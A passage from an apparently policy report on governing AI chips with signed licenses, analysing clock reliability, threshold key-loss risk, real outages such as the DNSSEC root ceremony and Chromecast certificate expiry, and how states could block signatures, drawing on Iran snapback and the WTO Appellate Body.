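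Time limits work only if the chip's clock is reliable. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for a guarantee processor, and Aarne and Petrie's update lifetimes depend on it. An owner whose ruleset is about to expire has a reason to slow the clock so that the old rules last longer, while an owner waiting for a sunset date has a reason to speed it up. A chip with both kinds of limit has to resist being slowed down as well as being sped up.

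The clock also has to run without outside power, perhaps for years in a warehouse, so it needs a battery. When the battery dies, the chip loses the date. If it restarted as though no time had passed, the owner of an expired ruleset could take out the battery and start again. If it restarted as though a long time had passed, removing the battery would trigger the sunset clause. The safe response is to wait for a signed message with the correct time, but that requires another key, and a sunset clause is supposed to work when no keys are left.

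Liquid's timelocks avoid this because they count Bitcoin blocks. A chip could in principle do the same for a sunset clause. The owner would show it several years of Bitcoin block records, which would take an enormous amount of computation to fake. This wouldn't work for expiring rules, because an owner could keep them from expiring by not showing the chip new blocks. Licenses that count work, like those in Petrie's 2024 design, don't need a clock. A chip that combined them with a sunset clause based on Bitcoin blocks therefore wouldn't need its own clock, as long as Bitcoin was still running when the sunset date arrived.

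## How often signing keys are lost, and how long recovery takes

If custodians rarely lose their keys and can replace a lost one within days, fail-closed chips would do honest owners little harm. If losses are common or take months to fix, owners need a long grace period, a backup signer or a different default. Governed chips have no track record, but the effect of a signing threshold can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and operators of several other systems have published detailed accounts of what happened when a key or certificate became unusable.

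### The chance that too few custodians are left

Suppose each custodian has a 2 percent chance (an illustrative figure) of losing its share in any year, one loss doesn't make another more likely, and nobody replaces a lost share before the year ends. If signing requires *k* of *n* shares, it becomes impossible once *n* − *k* + 1 shares are lost.

If all three custodians must sign, the scheme fails when any one of them loses their share. The chance that all three keep their shares in a given year is 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or 94.1 percent, so the chance of failure is about 5.9 percent a year.

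If any two of three can sign, it takes two losses. There are three possible pairs, and each pair has a 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 chance of being the only two to lose their shares. Adding the tiny chance that all three do gives

3 × 0.02<sup>2</sup> × 0.98 + 0.02<sup>3</sup> = 0.001184,

or about 0.12 percent of years.

The same reasoning works for any threshold scheme. If *p* is each custodian's chance of loss and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* custodians from *n*, the chance of failure is the sum of

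C(*n*, *j*) × *p*<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *j*</sup>

for every *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 up to *n*. For three of five, this comes to about 0.008 percent, or one year in 13,000. The answer depends heavily on the guess about *p*. If custodians lost their shares 5 percent of the time, a three-of-five scheme would fail about fifteen times as often, though that is still only 0.12 percent of years.

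### Why lost shares need prompt replacement

A chip might work for five years, and a lost share stays lost for the rest of that time unless someone replaces it. The table shows the chance that a scheme fails at some point in five years, again assuming that each custodian has a 2 percent chance of losing their share each year.

| Custodians who must sign | No replacement | Replacement at the end of each year | Replacement at the end of each month |
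|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.0003% |

A two-of-three scheme that replaces lost shares monthly is much safer than a three-of-five scheme that never replaces them, so regular replacement helps more here than two extra custodians. Replacement doesn't help the three-of-three scheme, because the first loss leaves too few custodians to authorize a new share.

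Custodians also can't repair a loss until they notice it. A custodian whose smart card has stopped working may not find out until they next need it, which could be years later if the scheme calls on the same few others each time. A regulator could address this by requiring every custodian to prove once a month that their share still works.

### One cause that hits every custodian

These figures are reliable only if custodians lose their shares independently. Suppose one loss in ten comes from something that destroys every share at once, such as a flaw in the one model of hardware security module that all the custodians bought. Each custodian still has about a 2 percent chance of losing its share, with 0.2 percent from the shared cause and 1.8 percent from its own mistakes.

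The two-of-three scheme now fails in 0.30 percent of years instead of 0.12. The three-of-five scheme fails in 0.21 percent of years, about 26 times as often as before. Adding more custodians barely helps, since no threshold can bring the figure below the 0.2 percent chance of the common flaw. (The all-of-three scheme does slightly better than before, at 5.5 percent, because some of the losses now coincide.)

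The security features of these devices can cause several of them to fail together. For example, a false alarm in shared software could make all of Liquid's modules delete their keys at once. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) points out that the most secure class of module needs constant power to detect tampering, and that its long-life battery can be a single point of failure. If custodians bought their modules at the same time, the batteries might also die at about the same time.

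Buying from different manufacturers, and using different software and buildings, would do more to prevent this than raising *n*.

### The cryptologists who lost an election result

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, held an election for three directors and four officers using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result, and all three parts were required. A governance key would sign messages instead of decrypting votes, but the arithmetic of how many parts must survive is the same.

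Voting closed on November 16. Two trustees uploaded their parts, but the third didn't (DIGIT, 2025). According to the association's statement, quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), the third trustee had "irretrievably lost their private key" through an honest mistake. Nobody could count the votes, so the association reran the election. The second vote opened on November 21 and was due to close on December 20 (IACR, 2025), 34 days after the first closed.

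The association had required all three trustees' keys so that no two trustees could collude to fix the result or read individual ballots. According to heise online's *WTF*, collusion had seemed a much greater risk than getting locked out. Afterwards the association switched to requiring two of the three keys and introduced a set procedure for handling them. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude. One suggested requiring three of five keys, so that the system could tolerate two lost keys and cheating would still take three people.

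It is hard to estimate a failure rate from this case. Helios's creator, Ben Adida, said errors were rare in its work with the association, according to a New York Times passage that a reader posted under Schneier's article. But the trustees were experts in this subject, and they still lost a key under a scheme that could not tolerate losing one. The loss was manageable because the members could vote again, but chips could recover from a lost governance key only if they could accept a new one.

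### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC lets computers check signatures on the translations, and trust in those signatures starts from a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), run by the nonprofit ICANN, keeps copies of the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. Every quarter, staff and outside custodians hold a ceremony to sign the working keys for the next quarter (*Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, CircleID, 2023).

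IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers, all from outside ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, to activate the root key. With a 2 percent yearly chance of loss, the formula predicts that too few officers would be left about once in 15 million years. After ten years, the root key ceremony ran into a problem unrelated to the officers.

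On February 11, 2020, the day before Root KSK Ceremony 40 was due to take place in California, routine maintenance revealed that a safe wouldn't open. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) told participants that the postponement was the first in ten years and wouldn't interrupt service. Repairs began that Friday. By late Saturday, workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock, and Davies announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, about 75 hours late.

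The delay did no harm because the signatures weren't needed until April, about seven weeks later. If the repair had taken too long, the participants could have moved to the Virginia site. IANA defines a disruption as a failure to sign within the required time, so it doesn't count a delay like this as one.

One postponement in 40 ceremonies is a good record, but ten years is too short to show that serious failures are rare. Even a system with a 26 percent chance of failing each year would have a one-in-twenty chance of going ten years without a failure.

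### A pandemic and a discontinued device

Two months after the safe jammed, the pandemic made it nearly impossible for custodians to travel. Needing only three of the seven didn't help, because the pandemic affected all of them at once. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a ceremony, signature checks would have started failing in July. ICANN planned to have its own staff stand in for the custodians on April 23. The Register (2020) adds that they would produce signatures covering nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible.

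That same month, IANA added signing far in advance to its disaster plan. A chip regulator couldn't safely do the same, because a nine-month stock of licenses signed in advance could delay a halt by nine months.

In April 2023, IANA learned that the manufacturer of its security modules was leaving the business. Every copy of the DNS root key was in that company's devices, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explained that owners couldn't transfer a key from them to another vendor's device. Verisign used the same model for its own signing key, so the decision affected both organizations.

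Nothing stopped working, and IANA bought spare modules in the hope of keeping the old model going for at least five years. But IANA could move to a different device only by creating a new root key, which software worldwide would have to be set to trust before the switch. ICANN planned to generate the key in 2024, publish it in the root zone from early 2025, and switch over in October 2026, three and a half years after the manufacturer's announcement. A key that IANA had generated in 2023 never went into use because it was also tied to the old devices.

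The replacement modules could still fail from a common cause because they share a vendor. ICANN chose a Thales model, and Wessels (2025) announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that Verisign was moving to Thales too.

A sudden failure of every module would have been far more serious. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff would then rebuild the key from an encrypted backup, which requires five of the seven people who hold recovery shares. If the backup were gone too, staff would generate and publish a new key, and name server operators would have to install it, which they would have good reason to do quickly. Chip owners could not install a new key if the public keys were wired into the circuit, as in Petrie's embedded design.

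### Two expired certificates

Mozilla and Google had outages caused by expired certificates, not lost keys. To recover, the companies had to get devices all over the world to accept a replacement. Replacing a governance key on chips already in use would involve the same step, so these outages are useful evidence of how long it takes.

Mozilla's Firefox browser loads only add-ons that Mozilla has signed. On May 4, 2019, a certificate needed to verify nearly all of its 15,000 add-ons expired. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), Firefox checks each user's add-ons about once a day, so the add-ons stopped working for some users before others. Engineers quickly sent out a patch that suppressed the check for users whose add-ons still worked.

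They shipped a new certificate in less than nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Part of the wait was due to good security, because the root key was offline in a secure location and an engineer had to drive there. Each wrongly made certificate then added another hour or two of testing. A carefully guarded governance key would be just as slow to reach in an emergency.

The repair also didn't reach some users, because Mozilla sent it through a system for running experiments, which many had switched off and which didn't exist on Android. *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* (Mooney, 2019) dates the last fix to May 24, almost three weeks after the outage began. By then, Mozilla had released eight versions of the repair add-on and six of the browser, partly to correct mistakes in earlier fixes (Mozilla, *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result*, 2019). Some users lost data stored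 in their add-ons.

Mozilla had known its certificate's expiry date for two years. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) explains that Mozilla had already generated a replacement. But the team responsible for signing believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates, as PC firmware generally does with Microsoft's old Secure Boot certificates. Firefox ignored them for one kind of certificate but not for the kind that expired, and nobody had tested the browser with its clock set forward. A threshold scheme would not have prevented this, but a chip regulator could avoid it by running a few test chips with their clocks set a month ahead.

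Google's outage lasted longer. Chromecasts are small devices that play video or music from a phone on a television or speaker. On March 9, 2025, Google's apps began rejecting two models from 2015 as "untrusted". Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) linked the problem to a ten-year certificate that expired that day. Owners could not fix it themselves, though the screensaver still worked, according to 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can't Cast in 'Untrusted' outage* (2025). Unofficial apps such as VLC also still worked because the rejection came from Google's apps, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*.

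Tom Hebb, an outside engineer, estimated that a fix could take more than a month, but Google was much faster. Google's *Regarding an issue with Chromecast 2nd gen and Chromecast Audio* (2025) reported that new firmware had begun to go out on March 13 and should reach all users the next day.

But many owners had already factory-reset their devices, and complained that Google's help pages had recommended it. Those devices then couldn't complete setup without a new version of Google's phone app, which didn't reach everyone until March 20. One owner got through setup by changing the phone's date to March 6, but still couldn't play anything.

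Something similar could happen in a data center, where restarting a faulty machine is among the first things an engineer tries. On a chip with Petrie's embedded off-switch, a restart would erase whatever allowance was left. Regulators would need to warn owners within hours not to restart their machines.

### How large a reserve would have been enough

| Case | Cause | What stopped | Time to recovery | Could it still accept a repair? |
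|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-key ceremony, 2020 | Safe wouldn't open | The ceremony, but no internet service | About 75 hours | Yes, and existing signatures were still valid |
| Firefox add-ons, 2019 | Expired certificate | Nearly all add-ons | 15 to 21 hours for most users, 20 days for the last fix | Yes, but the quickest channel missed some users |
| Chromecast, 2025 | Expired certificate | Playing media from Google's apps | 5 days for most devices, 11 days after a factory reset | Yes, but reset devices needed a new phone app first |
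| IACR election, 2025 | One trustee lost a key | The vote count | Never for the original votes; 34 days to the end of the second vote | No, but members could vote again |

These times can be used to estimate how many fail-closed chips a similar outage would stop. The example license in Petrie's 2024 design lasts a little under six days. If owners have no spares and their licenses run out at staggered times, an outage of 21 hours would stop about one chip in seven, 75 hours would stop about half, and five days would stop six in seven.

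If each chip had one spare license, every chip would get through all three outages, but a halt could take up to twelve days. Getting through the 34-day outage would require six spares, but a scheme that tolerated one lost key would have avoided it.

So accidents alone are a fairly weak argument against fail-closed chips that can hold a spare license and accept a new key. They are a much stronger argument against the embedded design, which can't accept a new key. Its chips need two licenses a day and have no reserve, so they would have stopped in every one of these cases.

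### Keys that rival states share

Everyone in these cases wanted the system to work again, and the people repairing it had the authority to do so. Mozilla, for example, controlled both the certificate and the browser. If one of several rival governments lost its key, the others might have to approve the replacement. They could doubt that the loss was an accident, and that government couldn't prove it was, because it could always have kept a copy. Recovery time would then depend on negotiations, and nothing in the table indicates how long those would take, even if no government was deliberately refusing to sign.

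The repair would also be harder to trust. Google could send new firmware to every Chromecast within days because owners accept Google's updates. A government that needed emergency firmware from a rival would probably want to inspect the code first, in case it contained a hidden way to disable the chips. Mozilla needed eight versions of its repair add-on. If several governments had to inspect each version, a fix that took hours could take months.

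Rivals might do better than ICANN and Verisign at avoiding a common device, because they wouldn't want to buy their security modules from one another. But a war or new sanctions could keep all the custodians from meeting, as the pandemic did. Although ICANN could replace absent custodians with its own staff, a treaty body couldn't let the host country's officials sign for everyone else.

No one was trying to destroy the keys in these cases, either. A state that had found a way around the locks on its own chips would have a motive to try, and we cannot infer from accident rates how often it would succeed.

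These failures also happened in public, which is why we know about them. A government that lost its key might keep quiet for as long as the other signers could meet the threshold, since admitting the loss would reveal how close the scheme was to failing. Nobody would then replace the missing key, and the next loss could leave too few signers to meet the threshold, stopping the chips.

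## Who gains from blocking a signature

When a custodian loses a key by accident, everyone involved usually wants to fix the problem. A deliberate block is harder to end because somebody benefits from it. What they gain depends on what the chip does by default when it receives no signature.

| What a chip does without a valid signature | What a blocker achieves | Who might want that |
|---|---|---|
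| Stops | Shuts down every chip that depends on the signature | A state with many chips outside the scheme, or one that wants a halt |
| Runs without restrictions | Frees owners from the rules | An owner who wants to train a forbidden model |
| Keeps its last ruleset | Freezes the rules | A state that has found a loophole in them |
| Falls back to a baseline ruleset | Halts frontier research but spares most services | A state that is behind in frontier research |

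### How many refusals it takes

A scheme that needs *k* of *n* signatures still works after *n* − *k* refusals. One more refusal blocks it.

| Scheme | Custodians needed to sign | Custodians needed to block | Could the blockers sign without the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | No |

In the two-of-three and three-of-five schemes, any group large enough to block a signature can also produce one, so at most one side in a dispute can do either. In the five-of-seven scheme, three custodians can block a signature but can't produce one. Two rival groups of three could each block whatever the other proposed, and on fail-closed chips that deadlock would cause a shutdown even if both groups wanted the chips to run.

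Aarne and Petrie suggest that some states could hold more votes than others, and that a large multinational company might negotiate a vote of its own. They say a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block new rules alone, but it needs *n* − *k* + 1. If five of seven votes are enough to pass a rule, a state needs three to block it, because with only two it can't stop the other five. A government that negotiated for *n* − *k* votes would have no veto, and might not realize this until the others outvoted it.

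### Owners can block signatures too

If licenses fail open, an owner can escape the rules without any custodian's help by discarding messages. Requiring more custodians to sign does not prevent this.

Web browsers with "soft-fail" revocation checking, which carry on when a check gets no answer, have the same weakness. On ImperialViolet, Langley considered an attacker who could intercept a victim's secure traffic but not the check. Langley thought this attacker would probably be a major network operator, which could find a way to block the check too. Langley wrote in ImperialViolet (2014) that soft-fail checking amounted to nothing, and that even a partial list of revoked certificates sent out with browser updates would be better.

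Kirk Hall, one of the first people to propose such a list, disagreed and wanted browsers to turn soft-fail checks back on. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, quotes Hall's argument that even if a tenth of the checks got no timely answer, the other nine-tenths would make users much safer. Markham replies with Langley's comparison of soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

Hall's argument works if checks fail at random, or if the attacker can't interfere with them. But an attacker who can block the check will make sure it fails. Fail-open licensing has the same problem. It might work well in a trial with cooperative owners, where nearly every license arrives on time, and still do nothing to stop a smuggler.

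With fail-closed chips, owners want the license to arrive, but an outsider may want to stop it. A hostile state could cut a data center's network connection. To shut the chips down, it would have to keep the connection down and stop any couriers until the chips' licenses expired. This is difficult if licenses last weeks, but much easier if they last half a day.

### Destroying a key on purpose

Someone who wants to free fail-open chips may find it easier to destroy keys than to steal enough of them to issue their own licenses. In a five-of-seven scheme, forging a license requires five key shares, but destroying three is enough to block all signatures.

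Backups help against sabotage. If each of the seven custodians keeps a second copy of their share in another building, a saboteur has to destroy both copies of three shares, six copies in all, to block a signature. However, a thief still needs only five shares and now has two places to look for each one.

Petrie recommends hardware security modules as a defense against key deletion, but these modules can also create a way to delete a key. Some, including Liquid's, erase their contents when they detect tampering. An intruder who couldn't extract a key might still be able to trigger the erasure. Custodians could keep an encrypted copy outside the module, but they would have to guard each copy too.

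Backing up a key share doesn't stop its custodian from deliberately destroying it, because they can destroy the backups too. They could then claim it was an accident, which the others would find hard to disprove. The only protection is for someone else to hold a copy of the share. A company might let its regulator hold one, but a government is unlikely to give one to a rival.

A custodian can also make a refusal to sign final by destroying their key, because pressure from the other custodians can then no longer produce a signature. If the chips fail closed and have the public keys wired into the circuit, a single custodian in a three-of-three scheme could permanently shut down the whole fleet by doing this.

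A state might attack a rival's keys to disable the rival's fail-closed chips. The attack would also harm the attacker if its own chips needed those keys. Aarne and Petrie describe one arrangement in which each device needs a license from the government of the place where its owner will use it. Destroying one government's key would then shut down only the chips that government licenses. Petrie also advises giving different batches of chips different keys, which would let a saboteur choose which chips to disable.

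If two rivals depend on the same key, destroying it disables the governed chips of both, but one may lose more than the other. Suppose state A has 100,000 governed chips and 50,000 older ones that need no license, while state B has 200,000 governed chips and 10,000 older ones. Before the attack, B has 40 percent more computing power than A. Afterwards, A has lost two-thirds of its chips but has five times as much computing power as B.

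Governments would have the most reason to block signatures in the early years of a licensing scheme, while many older, ungoverned chips were still in use. They might also keep those chips running longer as insurance against an attack on the keys. A treaty could reduce the incentive to block signatures by limiting each side's stock of ungoverned chips, but inspectors would have to find the chips to enforce the limit.

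### When an approver has escaped the rules

Suppose A, B and C each own a third of the world's governed chips, and the chips stop working unless all three sign each update. If A gets around the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign the next update, it soon has the only working chips. If the chips instead keep their last ruleset, or a majority can extend it, A has only a third of the working chips, but they are the only ones free of the rules. B and C can't release their chips to catch up, because firmware that lifted the rules would also need A's signature.

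Aarne and Petrie warn that this could concentrate power in one state, and that other states might take drastic and destabilizing steps to prevent it. They write that even the possibility could make many important states unwilling to join an agreement that enforces rules on their chips.

One remedy is to let any two of the three approvers release all the chips from the rules in an emergency. A's lead would then last only until B and C had evidence and agreed to sign. But any two approvers could also end the agreement at any time, even without evidence. That may be acceptable, since states can usually withdraw from treaties anyway.

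A state with a secret way around the rules also has a reason to keep signing, because refusing would draw attention to it. It would do better to approve each update, cheat quietly, and refuse only once it was far enough ahead or the others had caught it. Regular signatures are therefore poor evidence that an approver is following the rules.

### Two approvers against the third

Requiring a majority prevents any single approver from blocking a signature to extract concessions, but two of three still can. Aarne and Petrie point out that two approvers could refuse to extend the current rules until the third met their demands. They add that some people might welcome this, because the two could demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety.

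When a signature covers every chip, C might reasonably doubt A and B's threat to withhold it, because they would stop their own chips too. But if each license names the chip it is for, as in Petrie's 2024 design, and any two of three states can issue one, A and B can keep licensing their own chips and stop licensing C's. They would then lose very little by carrying out the threat, so C has to take it seriously.

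If two approvers can also pass new rules, they don't need to withhold a signature. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule throttling a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one state. The other states might pass such a rule over a political disagreement, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. This is why Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. But a state might accept majority rule if it had little idea whether it would end up in the majority.

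### What each side can demand

In 1978, the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal published a theory that explains why defaults matter in these disputes. They analyzed votes on public spending in which an agency proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that everyone knows in advance. The worse the fallback is for voters, the more the agency can get them to accept.

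For example, suppose voters want a school budget of $10 million and consider each dollar above that as bad as each dollar below it. If the fallback is $8 million, they will accept any proposal up to $12 million. If the fallback is $2 million, they will accept up to $18 million. An agency that wants the largest possible budget gains $6 million from the lower fallback, even though spending never falls to that level.

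The same reasoning applies to two approvers, states A and C, that must both sign new rules. Suppose C's AI industry is worth 100 units to C under the new rules, and A's is worth 20 to A. A demands concessions from C in return for signing. The table shows how much C would give up under different defaults, with made-up values for what each state keeps if the talks fail.

| If the talks fail | C keeps | A keeps | Most that C would concede to a final offer | What C concedes if they split the gains equally |
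|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stop | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Chips run at a baseline | 40 | 8 | 60 | 24 |
| The old rules continue | 95 | 19 | 5 | 2 |

The fourth column follows Romer and Rosenthal in assuming that A can make a single offer that C must take or leave. The last column assumes that both states can make offers and that they split the benefit of agreement equally. If the chips would otherwise stop, an agreement is worth 120 in total, so each state ends up with 60, and C gives A 40. A has leverage even here because it has less to lose from a shutdown.

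If the chips would instead lose all their restrictions, the advantage could move to C. Suppose that C would then get 110, because its developers could race ahead, while A would get only 5. C would sign the new rules only if A gave it at least 10 units, and A would be willing to give as many as 15.

A designer who chooses what the chips do without a signature also chooses which side has to make concessions. Stopping the chips favors the side that depends on them less, while lifting the restrictions favors the side that is less afraid of an uncontrolled race. If the chips continue under the old rules, neither side can threaten much by withholding its signature, as long as both find those rules acceptable.

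### Iran and the reversed veto

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lifted United Nations sanctions on the country. If Iran later broke its commitments, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary Security Council resolution to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore chose a different default: after a complaint, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so vetoing that vote would restore the sanctions.

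Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, got around this with a procedure known as snapback. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It worked as follows:

1. A state in the deal told the Council that it believed there had been a significant breach.
2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to.
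3. If the Council didn't adopt that resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically.

A permanent member could veto continued sanctions relief but not the return of sanctions. The second step also prevented anyone from stalling by failing to propose a resolution.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure in August 2025. On September 19, the resolution to continue Iran sanctions relief got four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, and the Council rejected that by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan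 of Action*. The 30 days ran out on September 27.

As Romer and Rosenthal's theory predicts, the three European states used the default to ask for concessions. They offered to delay snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to nuclear inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The two sides didn't reach a deal. The Europeans said Iran hadn't engaged seriously, while Iran said it had made good and workable proposals. A harsh default puts pressure on the parties to agree, but they may still end up with it.

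Resolution 2231 also had a sunset clause, which worked in Iran's favor. If nobody had triggered snapback by October 18, 2025, the resolution would have expired and the Council would have dropped the issue. The European states therefore had to act within weeks or lose the power to do so. A chip agreement with a sunset clause could lead to a similar dispute shortly before it expires.

### The sanctions came back without monitors

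Russia and China never accepted that snapback had happened. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they hold that the European states had no right to trigger it and that the whole resolution expired on October 18. Most other Council members think the sanctions are back in force, along with the committee that oversees them and its panel of experts.

The UN's Iran sanctions committee needs a chair and the panel needs members, and the Security Council has to agree on both. In April 2026, Russia and China rejected the candidates for the panel and apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. In September, the committee still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

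A week later, the Council voted on extending the panel's mandate, which was due to expire on September 26 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Eleven members voted in favor, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The panel had never started work because the Council had failed for a year to agree on its members (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

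Inaction restored the sanctions in 2025 and ended the mandate to monitor them in 2026. The drafters had protected the sanctions from a veto, but a veto could still block the appointments needed to enforce them.

A chip's default would be harder to resist than sanctions in one respect. Governments have to carry out sanctions, and a government that thinks they are invalid can ignore them. A fail-closed chip would stop working even if its owner rejected the legal arguments for stopping it. But a chip agreement would also need people to inspect data centers, investigate missing chips and replace lost keys. If appointing these people required unanimous consent, a state that couldn't block the chip's default could block their appointments instead.

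### How the World Trade Organization lost its appeals body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar weakness. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case and issues a report. The members then adopt the report unless they all agree to reject it, which the winner is unlikely to do. This rule, known as negative consensus, prevents the loser from vetoing the result. But either side can appeal before adoption, an exception mentioned in the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

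Appeals at the World Trade Organization go to a seven-seat Appellate Body. Its members are appointed by ordinary consensus, so any WTO member can block an appointment. The United States began refusing to fill vacancies during the first Trump administration, and all seven seats are now empty. *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* traces the current situation to December 11, 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, calls the result "a kind of limbo".

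The United States has used this itself. In January 2026, a panel found that some American clean-energy tax credits broke WTO rules because they favored domestic products. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) reports that the United States appealed on February 23. The next day it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the Appellate Body's seats, according to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026). Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the count has since reached 100.

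Countries still bring cases. On November 24, 2026, WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties (*Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). A ruling can still influence negotiations or public opinion, but if Brazil won, the United States could appeal that ruling too.

The United States stopped the WTO's Appellate Body from hearing new appeals by blocking appointments as judges' terms ended. A state could do the same to a chip regulator if its custodians served fixed terms and each new one needed unanimous approval. In a three-of-five scheme, one state would normally need two allies to block a signature. With a veto over appointments, it could instead wait until three seats were empty. If the chips were designed to fail closed, that state could shut down the whole fleet without any allies.

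A simple protection would be to let custodians stay in office until someone replaces them. A state that liked the current custodians would then have a reason to block their successors, but the current ones would keep signing. Another protection would be to name a substitute for each custodian at the start.

In both the Iran and WTO cases, the drafters had made sure that a single state couldn't veto the main decision, but the states that disliked the result found another step that still needed their consent. A designer of governed chips should look for every such step, including adding a new chip model to the scheme, replacing a public key and paying the staff who run the signing service.

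### When a signatory disappears

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved within five months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews how START and other arms-control and environmental treaties end. START had a 15-year term, a possible five-year extension and a right to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a party's supreme interests, but these provisions depended on both parties still existing.

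When the Soviet Union broke up, its strategic nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992, all four countries signed a protocol in Lisbon that made them parties to the START I treaty in the Soviet Union's place. The delay was manageable because the treaty hadn't yet taken effect and the weapons didn't need a new signature every few months. Governed chips with a three-month update lifetime would have expired before the four governments settled who was responsible.

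If an approver broke up into several states, its signing key would be hard to divide among them. Suppose one of three approvers splits into two states, and both leave with a copy of its key. A chip that follows Petrie and Aarne's procedure counts each signer only once, so the two can't supply two signatures. But either can sign in the old state's name, so both would have to refuse to block an update. If they split the key so that both must take part in signing, either can block the update. Giving each successor its own vote would instead require an update to the chips' list of approvers, and the other approvers might have to choose which successors to recognize before signing it.

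If two of the three approving states merged, the new state would hold two keys and could authorize updates alone under a two-of-three rule.

### When a signatory leaves

A state might also leave on purpose. Most of the treaties Finke reviews allow withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement to limit AI, partly because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build. With a three-month update lifetime, the notice period would include at least one update, which could remove the departing state from the list of approvers.

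Under a unanimous scheme, though, the departing state would have to sign that update. If it refused, nobody could install new rules after it left, and fail-closed chips would stop when the current rules expired. A two-of-three scheme would keep working, but both remaining states would have to sign, so either could block any new rules. A departure can make a later deadlock more likely even if it causes no immediate trouble.

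A departing state also has a problem if its chips are fail-closed, because they still need signatures from states it no longer cooperates with. Finke assumes that signatories can't halt one another's AI development by withholding keys, and treats the case where they can as more favorable. An agreement of that kind would be easier to enforce. But Finke also argues that states want a plausible way out, and that a state without one is more likely to break the rules. A state that couldn't leave without losing the use of its chips might not join.

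Governments may also disagree about whether a state has left an agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still don't recognize the withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired, but never formally withdrew. An approver could keep its key and its seat but stop signing. The chips would respond as if it had refused to sign, while governments argued about whether it had left.

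Finke proposes that an AI agreement last five years, during which a new organization would draw up the conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they couldn't agree on an extension, the limits would presumably lapse. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, the state that minded a lapse least could demand looser conditions as the deadline approached. An agreement that continued until the parties chose to end it would give the most cautious state more leverage.

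### Who inherits a regulator's keys

A national regulator can disappear more easily than a country. A legislature might abolish it, or stop paying its staff without formally abolishing it. If the chips fail closed, whoever happens to be guarding the regulator's keys would then decide whether an industry keeps running. If the chips keep their last ruleset, the keys matter only to someone who wants to change the rules, so people have less reason to fight over them.

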